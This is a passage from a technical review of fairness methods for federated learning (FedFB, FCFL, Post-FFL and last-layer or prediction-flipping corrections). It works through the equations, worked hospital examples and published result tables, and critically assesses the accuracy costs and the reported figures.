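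An example with two clients shows why averaging fails. At client 1, both groups have the same, very wide spread of feature values, so flagging everyone above 0 is fair. At client 2, the feature averages 3 in group 0 and −1 in group 1, so a fair classifier there needs thresholds of 2 and −2, which flag 84% of each group. Client 1's classifier would flag 99.9% of group 0 at client 2 but 16% of group 1, a gap of 0.84. Roughly a quarter of this gap remains after averaging, because client 1's classifier has half the weight and client 2 has half of all the people. According to Zeng and colleagues, averaging cannot reduce the overall gap below about 0.21, however strictly each client limits its own gap.

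When the clients have equal proportions of each group, the overall fairness gap is the average of the local gaps, so a classifier that is fair at every client is fair overall. Shared training can reach an overall gap of zero in this setting.

That no longer holds when the proportions differ, and pooled training then has an advantage. The formal proof covers only the extreme case in which each client has members of just one group. No client then has a local gap to limit, so shared training produces the same unfair model as training without limits. Zeng and colleagues note that shared training is at a disadvantage for some distributions but not all. They solved milder cases numerically, with two and three clients, and found that shared training fell further behind as the proportions diverged. The theorems compare the smallest gaps each approach can reach, but not the accuracy left at that point.

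A hospital may still be able to correct a model alone, despite the result on averaging. Averaging failed because client 1's classifier also made decisions about people at client 2. This doesn't happen if each hospital uses its corrected copy only on its own patients, and with equal proportions of each group, the whole network is fair too. But with unequal proportions, separate corrections can leave a global gap, and a hospital with only one group has nothing to correct. Real hospitals also have limited data, and estimates from a handful of patients are probably a bigger problem for a hospital working alone than anything in these theorems.

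In the appendix, Zeng and colleagues show that the best fair classifier on pooled data applies a different threshold for each group to the true probability of a positive outcome. This also supports correction after training, and it agrees with Hardt and colleagues' result on accurate scores. Applying these thresholds requires knowing the patient's group, so the argument for FedFB is stronger when decisions have to be attribute-blind.

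### FedFB's results

Zeng and colleagues tested demographic parity on one synthetic and three real datasets, each divided between two or three clients. The clients trained small neural networks for 10 global rounds, making 30 passes through their data in each round. The table shows accuracy followed by the demographic parity gap, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Synthetic | Adult | COMPAS | Bank |
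|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.6%, 0.406 | 82.9%, 0.153 | 65.5%, 0.167 | 89.8%, 0.026 |
| Separate fair models, averaged | 72.7%, 0.248 | 82.5%, 0.034 | 62.0%, 0.088 | 89.2%, 0.014 |
| Local fair training with FedAvg | 82.3%, 0.305 | 80.1%, 0.123 | 59.5%, 0.059 | 89.3%, 0.017 |
| FedFB | 72.5%, 0.051 | 80.4%, 0.028 | 60.6%, 0.086 | 88.3%, 0.000 |
| Fair training on pooled data | 72.6%, 0.028 | 81.4%, 0.010 | 61.6%, 0.036 | 88.3%, 0.000 |

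FedFB does best on the synthetic data, where it comes close to pooled training, although both lose 16 percentage points of accuracy. Its advantage on real data is much less clear. On Adult and COMPAS, averaging separate fair models gave almost the same gap as FedFB with higher accuracy. This weakens the practical argument for FedFB but doesn't contradict the theory, since these clients may not have had the opposing biases that the theorem requires.

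The zero gap on Bank, a dataset of telephone marketing calls, is probably an artefact. About 88.3% of the customers in the full dataset declined the offer, which matches FedFB's accuracy, so the model may predict "no" for everyone.

The strongest result on real data comes from logistic regression on Adult, where FedFB reduced the gap from 0.144 to 0.002 and accuracy fell from 83.7% to 82.0%. FedFB also worked well when the clients' group make-up differed. On the synthetic data, its gap was 0.058 with nearly identical clients and 0.013 with the most different ones. This makes sense because the weights depend on totals for the whole network.

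Zeng and colleagues also tested FedFB in Ezzeldin and colleagues' set-up and compared it with the published FairFed figures. On COMPAS, FedFB was both fairer and more accurate at every Dirichlet parameter. With the most uneven split, FedFB had a gap of 0.006 and an accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 0.048 and 59.4% for FairFed. On Adult, FairFed had a smaller gap with the most uneven split, 0.021 compared with 0.042, but lower accuracy. At the other four settings, FedFB was fairer but less accurate.

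A single FedFB run took 10 rounds, but Zeng and colleagues ran eight values of the step size $\alpha$ in parallel and kept the fairest result, so one usable model took 80 rounds of communication. AgnosticFair, an earlier method in which clients exchange information after every local update, needs far more. On Adult, it reached an accuracy of 79.0% and a gap of 0.032, both slightly worse than FedFB's.

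### FCFL: a limit at every client

FCFL addresses local fairness, and it also tries to keep the model accurate at every client. Let $l_k$ be the loss at client $k$, $g_k$ the gap between groups there, and $\varepsilon_k$ the largest gap allowed. (Cui and colleagues call $\varepsilon_k$ a "fairness budget", but it is unrelated to FairFed's $\beta$.) The problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \big[\,l_1(\theta),\ l_2(\theta),\ \dots,\ l_K(\theta)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(\theta) \le \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every client } k$$

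The square brackets mean that there are $K$ losses to minimise at once, and usually no single model is best for every client. FCFL looks for a Pareto optimal model, meaning that no other model within the limits has a lower loss at one client without a higher loss at another. There can be many such models, and FCFL chooses one that keeps the worst-off client's loss as low as possible.

Training has two stages. The first minimises the largest client loss within the fairness limits. Since the worst-off client can change from one step to the next, FCFL uses a smooth version of the maximum:

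$$\hat{l} = \delta \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,l_k/\delta}$$

For losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the smooth maximum is 0.617 at $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.600 at $\delta = 0.01$. FCFL reduces $\delta$ whenever training settles. It also combines the excesses over the fairness limits, $g_k - \varepsilon_k$, into one smooth maximum $\hat{g}$, which should be at most zero.

Each step then needs a direction $d$ for the parameters. The gradients $\nabla\hat{l}$ and $\nabla\hat{g}$ point in the directions in which the worst loss and the worst excess rise fastest. For a small step, the change in $\hat{l}$ is proportional to the product $d \cdot \nabla\hat{l}$, so a negative product means that the loss falls. Searching through every possible direction would be very slow for a model with many parameters. FCFL considers only mixtures of the two gradients, with the sign reversed:

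$$d = -\big[\,u\,\nabla\hat{l} + (1-u)\,\nabla\hat{g}\,\big], \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

If the model is within the limits, FCFL chooses the mixture that lowers $\hat{l}$ fastest. If it is outside them, FCFL chooses the one that lowers $\hat{g}$ fastest without raising $\hat{l}$. For example, a model with two parameters might have $\nabla\hat{l} = (2, 0)$ and $\nabla\hat{g} = (-1, 1)$. Using only the fairness gradient ($u = 0$) gives $d = (1, -1)$, which raises $\hat{l}$. Setting $u = 1/3$ gives $d = (0, -2/3)$, which lowers $\hat{g}$ and leaves $\hat{l}$ unchanged.

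If the two gradients are exactly opposed, no direction narrows the gap without raising the loss. A model outside the limits then gets stuck there, so it helps to start from a model that is already fair. Cui and colleagues point out that one is always available, because a model that flags everyone has no gap.

The second stage starts from the resulting model and lowers the average loss. It moves the model along mixtures of all the clients' gradients, using only directions that raise neither any client's loss nor $\hat{g}$. The server finds each mixture by linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. According to Cui and colleagues' analysis, the time this takes grows roughly as $K^{2.38}$, so doubling the number of clients makes it take about five times as long.

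Communication is probably the larger overhead. In the published algorithm, the server takes one step for each exchange with the clients, so it loses the communication savings that FedAvg gets from long local training. Each client also has to send two gradients, one for its loss and one for its gap, and each gradient is as large as the model. The second stage compares the clients' gradients individually, which secure aggregation would not allow.

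### Results from eleven hospitals

Cui and colleagues tested FCFL on eICU, a database of intensive-care stays that splits naturally by hospital, with 11 hospitals as the clients. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a stay would last longer than a week. Race was the sensitive attribute, and the model did not take it as an input.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy at the worst hospital | Largest demographic parity gap |
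|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Pareto training | 65.8% | 61.4% | 0.119 |
| AgnosticFair | 69.5% | 60.1% | 0.115 |
| FedAvg with a fairness penalty | 67.6% | 59.3% | 0.110 |
| FCFL, limit 0.10 | 69.1% | 61.4% | 0.093 |
| FCFL, limit 0.05 | 69.1% | 60.9% | 0.068 |

FCFL had the smallest gaps and lost little accuracy. However, with a limit of 0.05, its largest gap was 0.068, with a standard deviation of 0.011 over five runs. This may be because FCFL uses a surrogate for the decision, because the model met the limit on its training data but exceeded it on new patients, or because training reached a point where no allowed direction would narrow the gap. A model may therefore exceed the limit a hospital sets.

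Another experiment set each hospital's limit as a fraction of the gap it had without any limits. As the fraction fell from 1.0 to 0.2, the largest gap dropped from about 0.20 to 0.05, and accuracy at the worst hospital went from 62% to 60%. These limits avoid an abrupt correction at hospitals with severe gaps, but they allow larger gaps where the model is most unfair. Because all the hospitals share one model, a strict limit at one can reduce accuracy at another. Cui and colleagues suggest letting clients try several combinations of limits and vote on them.

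On the Adult dataset, one client held data on people with doctorates and the other held data on everyone else. Without fairness limits, the equal opportunity gaps between racial groups at the two clients were 0.105 and 0.183. A limit of 0.05 reduced both gaps considerably and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points for people with doctorates and two for the others. FCFL also met a demographic parity limit of 0.01 at both clients, whereas AgnosticFair and FedAvg with a fairness penalty met a limit of 0.05 but not 0.01. Cui and colleagues reported no round counts or running times for any of these experiments.

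FCFL controls only local gaps, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a global gap may remain. Local gaps may remain under FedFB, which controls only the global gap. In their 2025 comparison, Duan and colleagues list one training-time method that covers both, EquiFL from 2024. The training-time half of *FedFACT* also limits both. Its surrogate loss is designed so that minimising it exactly would produce the same decisions as directly solving the inner problem of its constrained optimisation.

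## Post-FFL: one linear program solved after training

With FCFL, a hospital network that wants a stricter fairness limit has to train its model again. Post-FFL, which Duan and colleagues introduced in May 2024, leaves FedAvg unchanged and corrects the trained model's decisions. The server collects a few frequencies from each client, solves one linear program and sends each client the rates at which to change the model's decisions.

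At least one post-processing method for federated learning is older than Duan and colleagues' paper, which they call "the first to apply post-processing in FL". In *PrivFairFL* (2022), Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues chose a separate decision threshold for each group after federated training. Their clients encrypt every score, label and group by splitting it into shares that reveal nothing on their own. Several servers then compute the error rates at 1,001 possible thresholds without seeing any record, and add noise to protect individuals. Salazar and colleagues classify this method as post-processing, along with FedFaiREE, which also sets thresholds by group. Post-FFL differs by correcting each client separately and by also aiming for equal accuracy at every client.

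### Eight frequencies and four probabilities

The procedure has four steps.

1. The clients and the server train a model with FedAvg. The model gives each person a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{Y}$.
2. Each client applies the model to its own training records and sorts them by prediction, true label and group. There are eight combinations, and the client sends the server the share of its records in each.
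3. The server combines these shares with the clients' sizes, solves a linear program and returns four probabilities to each client.
4. For each new person, the client draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no larger than the relevant probability, the client keeps the model's prediction. Otherwise it reverses the prediction.

The four probabilities cover negative and positive predictions in each of the two groups. If $\tilde{Y}$ is the corrected prediction, then

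$$z_j^{ac} = \Pr(\tilde{Y} = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{Y} = j,\, A = a,\, C = c)$$

is the probability that client $c$ keeps a prediction of $j$ for someone in group $a$. With $z_1^{0c} = 0.9$, for instance, client $c$ keeps 90% of the positive predictions for group 0 and turns the rest into negatives. (One formula in the published paper swaps the conditions for positive and negative predictions. The definition and the algorithm both follow the rule given here, as does the formula that Duan and colleagues printed in an earlier draft.)

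The corrected classifier's prediction depends on a person's sensitive attribute and on which client, such as a hospital, they belong to. Because of the random draw, two patients with identical records can get different predictions at the same hospital.

The server needs each client's frequencies separately, so secure aggregation would not be enough. At a small clinic, one of the eight frequencies might describe a single patient. Pentyala and colleagues' method protects such patients better but requires much more cryptography.

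### The linear program

Let $\mathrm{TP}^{ac}$ be the share of everyone in the network who belongs to group $a$ at client $c$, is ill and gets a correct positive prediction. $\mathrm{FN}^{ac}$, $\mathrm{FP}^{ac}$ and $\mathrm{TN}^{ac}$ are the corresponding shares for missed cases, false alarms and correct negatives. A missed case remains an error if the client keeps the prediction, while a correct negative becomes an error if the client reverses it. Positive predictions work the same way, so the overall error rate after correction is

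$$E(z) = \sum_{c}\sum_{a}\Big[\mathrm{FN}^{ac} z_0^{ac} + \mathrm{TN}^{ac}(1-z_0^{ac}) + \mathrm{FP}^{ac} z_1^{ac} + \mathrm{TP}^{ac}(1-z_1^{ac})\Big]$$

The true positive rate of group $a$ includes the ill patients whose positive predictions survive and those whose negative predictions the clients reverse:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_a(z) = \frac{\sum_c \big[\mathrm{TP}^{ac} z_1^{ac} + \mathrm{FN}^{ac}(1-z_0^{ac})\big]}{\Pr(Y=1, A=a)}$$

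Both expressions are linear in the unknown probabilities, so Post-FFL can limit the real gap directly instead of a surrogate:

$$\min_z\ E(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathrm{TPR}_0(z) - \mathrm{TPR}_1(z)| \le \varepsilon, \quad |E_c(z) - \bar{E}(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } c, \quad 0 \le z \le 1$$

Here $E_c$ is the error rate at client $c$ and $\bar{E}$ is the plain average of the clients' error rates. The strict version sets $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero. With seven clients there are only 28 unknowns, so the server can try many combinations of limits without further training.

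In an example with only the first constraint, a single hospital has 100 ill women, 100 healthy women, 100 ill men and 100 healthy men.

| Patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 70 | 80 |
| Ill, missed | 30 | 20 |
| Healthy, flagged | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 90 | 80 |

Dividing the table's entries by 400 gives the eight frequencies. The model is right for 320 of the 400 patients, or 80%, and the equal opportunity gap is 0.10. One way to close the gap is to reverse a third of the negative predictions for women. This finds 10 more ill women but causes 30 false alarms, for a net increase of 20 errors. The other way is to reverse one in eight of the positive predictions for men. This misses 10 more ill men and avoids 2.5 false alarms on average, which adds only 7.5 errors. The best solution is therefore $z = 0.875$ for men's positive predictions and 1 for everything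 else, which lowers accuracy to 78.1%.

The correction makes the model fair by missing more ill men, without helping any women. This happens because the objective counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. The result can be worse when illness is rare. For the imaginary pneumonia model, the most accurate solution with no gap flags nobody. A hospital would need to give missed cases more weight in the objective or set a minimum true positive rate. Either change would keep the program linear.

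With several clients, the changes tend to fall where they reduce accuracy least. The strict program has at most $K$ independent fairness constraints for $K$ clients, so by a standard result on linear programs, some optimal solution has at most $K$ of the $4K$ probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Each of the others is 0 or 1, which means a client keeps all predictions of one kind or reverses them all. The global gap may therefore close through large changes at one hospital, which can create a local gap there because the program doesn't constrain local fairness.

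### Equal accuracy at every client

Duan and colleagues justify the second target with the example of a city's clinics. Equal opportunity concerns only people who are ill, so it doesn't prevent a model from directing unnecessary treatment to some neighbourhoods. Accuracy also counts healthy people, and equal accuracy would mean the model serves every neighbourhood equally well. They call this community fairness and measure it by the difference between the highest and lowest client accuracy.

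The idea comes from *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019). Its training method, q-FedAvg, raises each client's loss to the power $q+1$ before averaging, so clients with high losses count for more. At $q = 0$, q-FedAvg is the same as FedAvg, and larger values of $q$ push the clients' accuracies closer together.

However, Li and colleagues wanted more uniform accuracies, not identical ones. They wrote that identical accuracy on every device "does not make sense" when the devices' data vary so much.

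Reversing predictions to reach this target sacrifices a particularly large amount of accuracy. Suppose the model is right for 92% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another. To equalise them, the first hospital can reverse one in seven of its predictions at random, which lowers its accuracy to 80% and gains the second hospital nothing. Reversing a group of predictions raises a client's accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong, for example if most of the women the model flags are healthy. If no client has such a group, strict equality leaves every client no more accurate than the worst one was before.

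Training-time methods can do better because they change what the model learns. Li and colleagues tested q-FedAvg on Adult, split by doctorate as in Cui and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.4% at the doctoral client and fell only from 83.3% to 82.4% at the other.

### What each target costs

Duan and colleagues used the same division of Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They also tested HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses. They simulated five clients, each with patients from one age band, and compared people over 60 with everyone else. Each client therefore had only one group, apart from a few patients of unknown age. Here, equal opportunity meant detecting basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, at the same rate in both groups.

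With more than two classes, a client replaces a predicted class with another one at random instead of reversing it. Seven diagnoses require 98 probabilities per client, 49 for each group, but the program is still linear.

The relaxed rows below use $\varepsilon = 0$, with $\delta = 0.04$ on Adult and $\delta = 0.10$ on the skin images. "Client difference" is the highest client accuracy minus the lowest.

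| Method | Adult: accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Client difference | Skin images: accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Client difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.854 | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.769 | 0.092 | 0.311 |
| Post-FFL, strict | 0.780 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.623 | 0.012 | 0.089 |
| Post-FFL, relaxed | 0.841 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.034 | 0.242 |
| FairFed | 0.846 | 0.017 | 0.362 | 0.673 | 0.001 | 0.420 |
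| q-FedAvg | 0.811 | 0.337 | 0.002 | 0.730 | 0.071 | 0.267 |

Only strict Post-FFL brings both measures far below FedAvg's on both datasets. But it is the least accurate method on both, and on Adult it is 6.6 percentage points less accurate than FairFed.

Most of this loss comes from equalising the clients' accuracies, as Duan and colleagues' results on Adult for different limits make clear:

| Accuracy on Adult | δ = 0 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.04 |
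|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.841 |
| ε = 0.02 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.837 |
| ε = 0.04 | 0.758 | 0.797 | 0.839 |

In the first row, loosening $\delta$ to 0.04 recovers 6.1 of the 7.4 points lost under the strict correction. Loosening $\varepsilon$ recovers nothing. On the skin images, loosening $\delta$ to 0.10 recovers 11.3 of the 14.6 points lost. The relaxed programs still restrict client accuracy somewhat, so enforcing equal opportunity alone might lose even fewer points. Duan and colleagues didn't report a run without the second target, which would have been the natural comparison with FairFed.

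In the first column, accuracy unexpectedly falls as $\varepsilon$ becomes looser, and the linear program's predicted losses rise from 0.074 to 0.096. A looser limit can't make the best solution worse on the same data, so the rows probably come from different training runs or different divisions of the data. Differences of one or two points between rows therefore mean little. The effect of $\delta$ is much larger and appears in every row.

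With the relaxed limit, Post-FFL almost matches FairFed's accuracy on Adult and has a smaller equal opportunity gap. On the skin images it is 6.3 points more accurate than FairFed, but its gap is larger. It does little for the second target at these settings. The client difference on Adult falls only from 0.124 to 0.091. (A $\delta$ of 0.04 allows a difference of 0.08, because one client can be 0.04 above the average and another 0.04 below it.)

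On Adult, the doctoral client must have only about 1% of the records, because Li and colleagues' average accuracy over both clients (83.2%) is so close to the larger client's (83.3%). If the doctoral client was again the less accurate one in Duan and colleagues' experiment, the strict correction raised its accuracy from about 73% under FedAvg to about 78%. The larger client, which has nearly all the records, would have dropped seven points to the same level.

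These figures come from single runs. Over five runs on Adult, strict Post-FFL averaged 0.75 (with a 95% margin of 0.03) and FedAvg averaged 0.85, so the usual loss is closer to 10 points. On the skin images, strict Post-FFL averaged 0.58 and FedAvg averaged 0.74.

The correction lowered accuracy much less on a third dataset, where the task was to predict whether a patient with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days. The seven clients were sources of admission, such as the emergency room or a referral from a clinic, and the sensitive group was African-American women over 60. In a single run, strict limits lowered accuracy from 0.833 to 0.812, the equal opportunity gap from 0.057 to 0.008 and the client difference from 0.083 to 0.021. But the gap did not follow $\varepsilon$ reliably. With $\varepsilon = 0$ it was 0.034 at $\delta = 0.02$ and 0.047 at $\delta = 0.04$, although the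 program had set it to zero on the training records. The program's limits hold exactly only for the records used to compute the frequencies, and the test data probably contained few readmitted patients from the sensitive group, so the estimated rates would be noisy.

In an earlier draft, Duan and colleagues also tried to reach both targets through training, by averaging the FairFed and q-FedAvg models in different proportions. With 30% FairFed, the client difference on Adult was 0.040 and accuracy was 0.848, but the equal opportunity gap stayed at 0.113. With 70% FairFed, the gap fell to 0.056, but the client difference rose to 0.168. No mixture did well on both. The 30% result suggests a less demanding approach that the experiments don't cover, which is to bring the clients' accuracies closer together during training and then use the linear program only for equal opportunity.

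### Predicting the loss in advance

Duan and colleagues prove that the strict program always has a solution. For example, setting every probability to 0.5 satisfies its constraints. Each answer is then a coin toss, so both groups have a true positive rate of 0.5 and every client has an accuracy of 0.5. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that a useful fair classifier exists.

A second theorem gives a formula for error rates that no strictly fair correction can achieve. As stated, however, it can't rule out any error rate, because the formula divides by the square of the smallest singular value of the constraint matrix, which is zero whenever some constraints are redundant. The constraints on client accuracy are always redundant, because the clients' deviations from their average add up to zero.

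The third theorem is more useful. Keeping every prediction means setting every $z$ to 1, which gives back FedAvg's accuracy. The accuracy lost by any other solution is

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{a}\Big[(\mathrm{FN}^{ac}-\mathrm{TN}^{ac})(z_0^{ac}-1) + (\mathrm{FP}^{ac}-\mathrm{TP}^{ac})(z_1^{ac}-1)\Big]$$

In the one-hospital example, only men's positive predictions change. The loss in accuracy is (0.05 − 0.20) × (0.875 − 1) = 0.019, which matches the fall from 80% to 78.1%. A network can therefore calculate how much accuracy it would lose under each limit before adopting it.

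On held-out data, the predicted loss was within 0.007 of the actual loss on Adult and within 0.004 on the diabetes data. On the skin images, it was too low at all nine settings, by up to 0.023. For one relaxed setting, the program predicted a loss of 0.023, but the actual loss was 0.045. This is probably because the frequencies came from the network's training images, on which networks usually make fewer mistakes.

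The result that Duan and colleagues call the minimum loss is the minimum only among corrections that keep or change finished decisions. In the example, the hospital withdraws one in eight flags from men at random, so a man with a score of 0.99 is as likely to lose his flag as a man with a score of 0.51. Withdrawing the flags with the lowest scores would probably miss fewer ill men for the same reduction in false alarms. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that working from a fixed set of classifiers may limit accuracy, and in 2025 they moved to a method that uses scores.

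### Different clients and training settings

Duan and colleagues also applied the correction in their heterogeneity test on Adult, which used three resampled pairs of clients. When the clients were alike, the correction lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, from 0.817 to 0.799. (Their text gives the drop as 0.108, which doesn't match these accuracies.) When one client had only men and the other only women, it lowered accuracy by 11 points and reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.320 to 0.046. The server could measure that gap only because it had both clients' frequencies. When the clients differed in both sex and income, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

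The case with separate sexes also illustrates levelling down. The correction lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 0.784 to 0.745 at one client and from 0.929 to 0.751 at the other, so even the client that had done worse lost accuracy.

The most extreme result comes from the skin images, in a test where the two age groups were at different clients:

| Accuracy at each client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
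| FedAvg | 0.865 | 0.932 | 0.637 | 0.447 | 0.270 |
| Post-FFL, strict | 0.344 | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 0.334 |

The corrected model meets both fairness targets almost perfectly, but average accuracy fell from 0.675 to 0.330. Client 5 gained six points and the other four lost between 10 and 62. A hospital would be unlikely to accept such a model. The equal opportunity gap was only 0.076 before the correction, so trying to equalise accuracies must have caused nearly all of the loss.

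When the skin-image clients were alike, the model had little unfairness to correct. After the correction, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.002 to 0.007, and the client difference rose from 0.034 to 0.056. Correcting a model that is already fair can thus add noise and make it slightly worse.

Duan and colleagues also varied how FedAvg trained the Adult model, again with men's and women's data at separate clients. They tried three batch sizes, each with either one or five passes through the local data per round. In all six cases, the corrected gap and the client difference were both below 0.02. They concluded that Post-FFL is not very sensitive to these settings.

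That holds for fairness but not for accuracy, where the loss ranged from 9.6 to 19.5 points. Both extremes used the same batch size:

| Local passes per round | FedAvg accuracy | FedAvg equal opportunity gap | Post-FFL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.440 | 0.668 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.300 | 0.759 |

Someone who chose between these models by accuracy before correction would pick the first and end up nine points worse off. At all three batch sizes, five local passes led to a smaller loss than one. A network that plans to correct its model should therefore compare candidates after correction, which requires solving only one small linear program for each.

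### Rounds and seconds

Duan and colleagues compared costs by training every method on one machine:

| Cost | Adult: FedAvg | FairFed | q-FedAvg | Skin images: FedAvg | FairFed | q-FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds until training settled | about 5 | about 20 | over 1,000 | about 10 | about 15 | over 200 |
| Seconds per round | 0.63 | 16.4 | 0.64 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 10.9 |
| Total seconds | 3.2 | 329 | over 639 | 106 | 210 | over 2,173 |

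The figures given for Post-FFL are FedAvg's, so they leave out the time to compute the frequencies, exchange them and solve the linear program. The omission is probably harmless, since a client with a yes-or-no model only has to send eight numbers and receive four, and does this once.

FairFed took four times as many rounds as Post-FFL on Adult and one and a half times as many on the skin images. These figures, from Duan and colleagues, don't support their claim that Post-FFL needs an order of magnitude fewer rounds. The total times differ by a factor of about 100 on Adult but only 2 on the skin images.

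Most of the difference on Adult comes from the 16.4 seconds FairFed took per round. In the earlier draft, Duan and colleagues attribute this time to computing the local and global gaps each round. But FedAvg completes a whole round of training on the same data in 0.63 seconds, and testing a model normally takes less time than training it on the same records. The extra 16 seconds are therefore more likely to come from how this version of FairFed was programmed than from the method itself. With an efficient implementation, the advantage on Adult might be closer to the fourfold difference in rounds.

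The comparison with q-FedAvg depends heavily on $q$. Duan and colleagues used $q = 4$ on Adult, whereas Li and colleagues used 0.01 and 2 on the same dataset. On four other datasets, Li and colleagues found that the values of $q$ that made accuracy more uniform did not slow training much.

In 2025, Duan and colleagues claimed smaller reductions for their score-based method, of 20% in communication and 33% in computation compared with the best existing methods.

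## Local correction: each client adjusts the finished model on its own data

Post-FFL needs the server once more after training. In January 2025, Zhou and Goel proposed correcting the model without the server. The clients train a model with ordinary FedAvg, and each then corrects its own copy using only its own records.

The clients never send information about sensitive attributes, and they don't have to agree on a definition of fairness. One hospital could equalise true positive rates between women and men, another could compare age groups, and a third could use the model unchanged if it sees no need for a correction. The drawback is that each client can measure and correct only the gap between groups in its own data.

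Zhou and Goel tested two corrections. One flips some of the model's predictions at random, and the other retrains the last layer of the network.

### Flipping predictions at one client

The flipping method is the one that Hardt and colleagues proposed for models that give only a yes or no. It resembles Post-FFL, but each client solves its own program, and the program requires equalised odds instead of equal opportunity. The client looks for four probabilities,

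$$p_{ja} = \Pr(\tilde{Y} = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = j,\, A = a)$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is again the corrected prediction. Thus $p_{1a}$ is the share of positive predictions for group $a$ that the client keeps, and $p_{0a}$ is the share of negative predictions that it turns into positives. The corrected rates for the group are

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_a = p_{1a}\,\mathrm{TPR}_a + p_{0a}(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a), \qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}_a = p_{1a}\,\mathrm{FPR}_a + p_{0a}(1-\mathrm{FPR}_a)$$

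If $r_a$ is group $a$'s share of the client's records and $q_a$ is the share of that group with $Y = 1$, the linear program is

$$\min_p\ \sum_{a} r_a\Big[q_a\big(1-\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_a\big) + (1-q_a)\,\widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}_a\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_0 = \widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_1, \qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}_0 = \widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}_1, \qquad 0 \le p_{ja} \le 1$$

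The correction here minimizes the overall error rate, though Hardt and colleagues also allow the two kinds of error to be weighted differently. Zhou and Goel used the implementation in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM.

Suppose that a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for the men at one hospital, and rates of 0.6 and 0.1 for the women. Half of the patients of each sex are ill. The best solution is to keep 78.125% of the men's positive predictions and to turn 6.25% of the women's negative predictions into positives. For 1,000 men and 1,000 women, this gives the following averages:

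| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged, of 500 | 400 | 312.5 | 300 | 312.5 |
| Healthy patients flagged, of 500 | 100 | 78.1 | 50 | 78.1 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.15625 | 0.1 | 0.15625 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.734 | 0.75 | 0.734 |

Both gaps close, but both groups lose accuracy, and the men's accuracy falls below the women's original 0.75. The hospital finds 12.5 more ill women but also raises 28 more false alarms among women, and it misses 87.5 more ill men.

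Plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis shows why the program can't simply raise the women's true positive rate to 0.8. For the men, flagging nobody gives the point (0, 0), flagging everybody gives (1, 1), following the model gives (0.2, 0.8), and reversing every prediction gives (0.8, 0.2). Random flipping can reach every point in the quadrilateral with these four corners, and no others. The women's quadrilateral also has corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but its other two are at (0.1, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.4).

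A fair correction has to lie in both quadrilaterals. The men's original point is outside the women's quadrilateral, because at a false positive rate of 0.2, flipping predictions can give women a true positive rate of at most 0.644. The most accurate point in the overlap is where the upper edges of the two quadrilaterals cross, at a false positive rate of 0.15625 and a true positive rate of 0.625.

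A hospital that wanted only equal opportunity could keep 75% of the men's positive predictions and leave the women's unchanged. Both true positive rates would then be 0.6. Average accuracy would be only slightly higher, at 0.738 instead of 0.734, but the women's accuracy would stay at 0.75.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this kind of loss. When a model works badly for one group, equalised odds shifts the burden of those errors from that group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. The argument is weaker in a federation, because the hospital that loses accuracy controls only part of the training.

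### Retraining the last layer

A neural network's earlier layers turn an X-ray into a list of numbers that describe it, and the last layer combines these numbers into a score. In the second correction, each client freezes the earlier layers and trains the last one for a few more passes on its own records. It minimises

$$L = \alpha_{ft}\,\ell + \ell', \qquad \ell' = |\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1| + |\mathrm{FPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_1|$$

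where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. The weight $\alpha_{ft}$ multiplies the accuracy term, so a smaller value puts more emphasis on fairness. Zhou and Goel set it to 1 for heart traces and 0.1 for chest X-rays.

Unlike flipping, this correction doesn't require the patient's group when making a decision, unless the network already takes it as an input. However, somebody has to tune its settings. Zhou and Goel recommend it only for networks with several layers, because in a one-layer network the last layer is the whole model.

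The idea comes from *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which used pooled data. Large networks can memorise their training records and so look fair on them without being fair to anyone else, and the method was designed to avoid this. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only about 1% of the images show blond men. On UTKFace, the task was to tell whether a person is older than 35. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both. The table shows weighted accuracy and the equalised odds gap on test images, averaged over 20 runs.

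| Training | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network with a fairness term | 0.914, 0.499 | 0.804, 0.141 |
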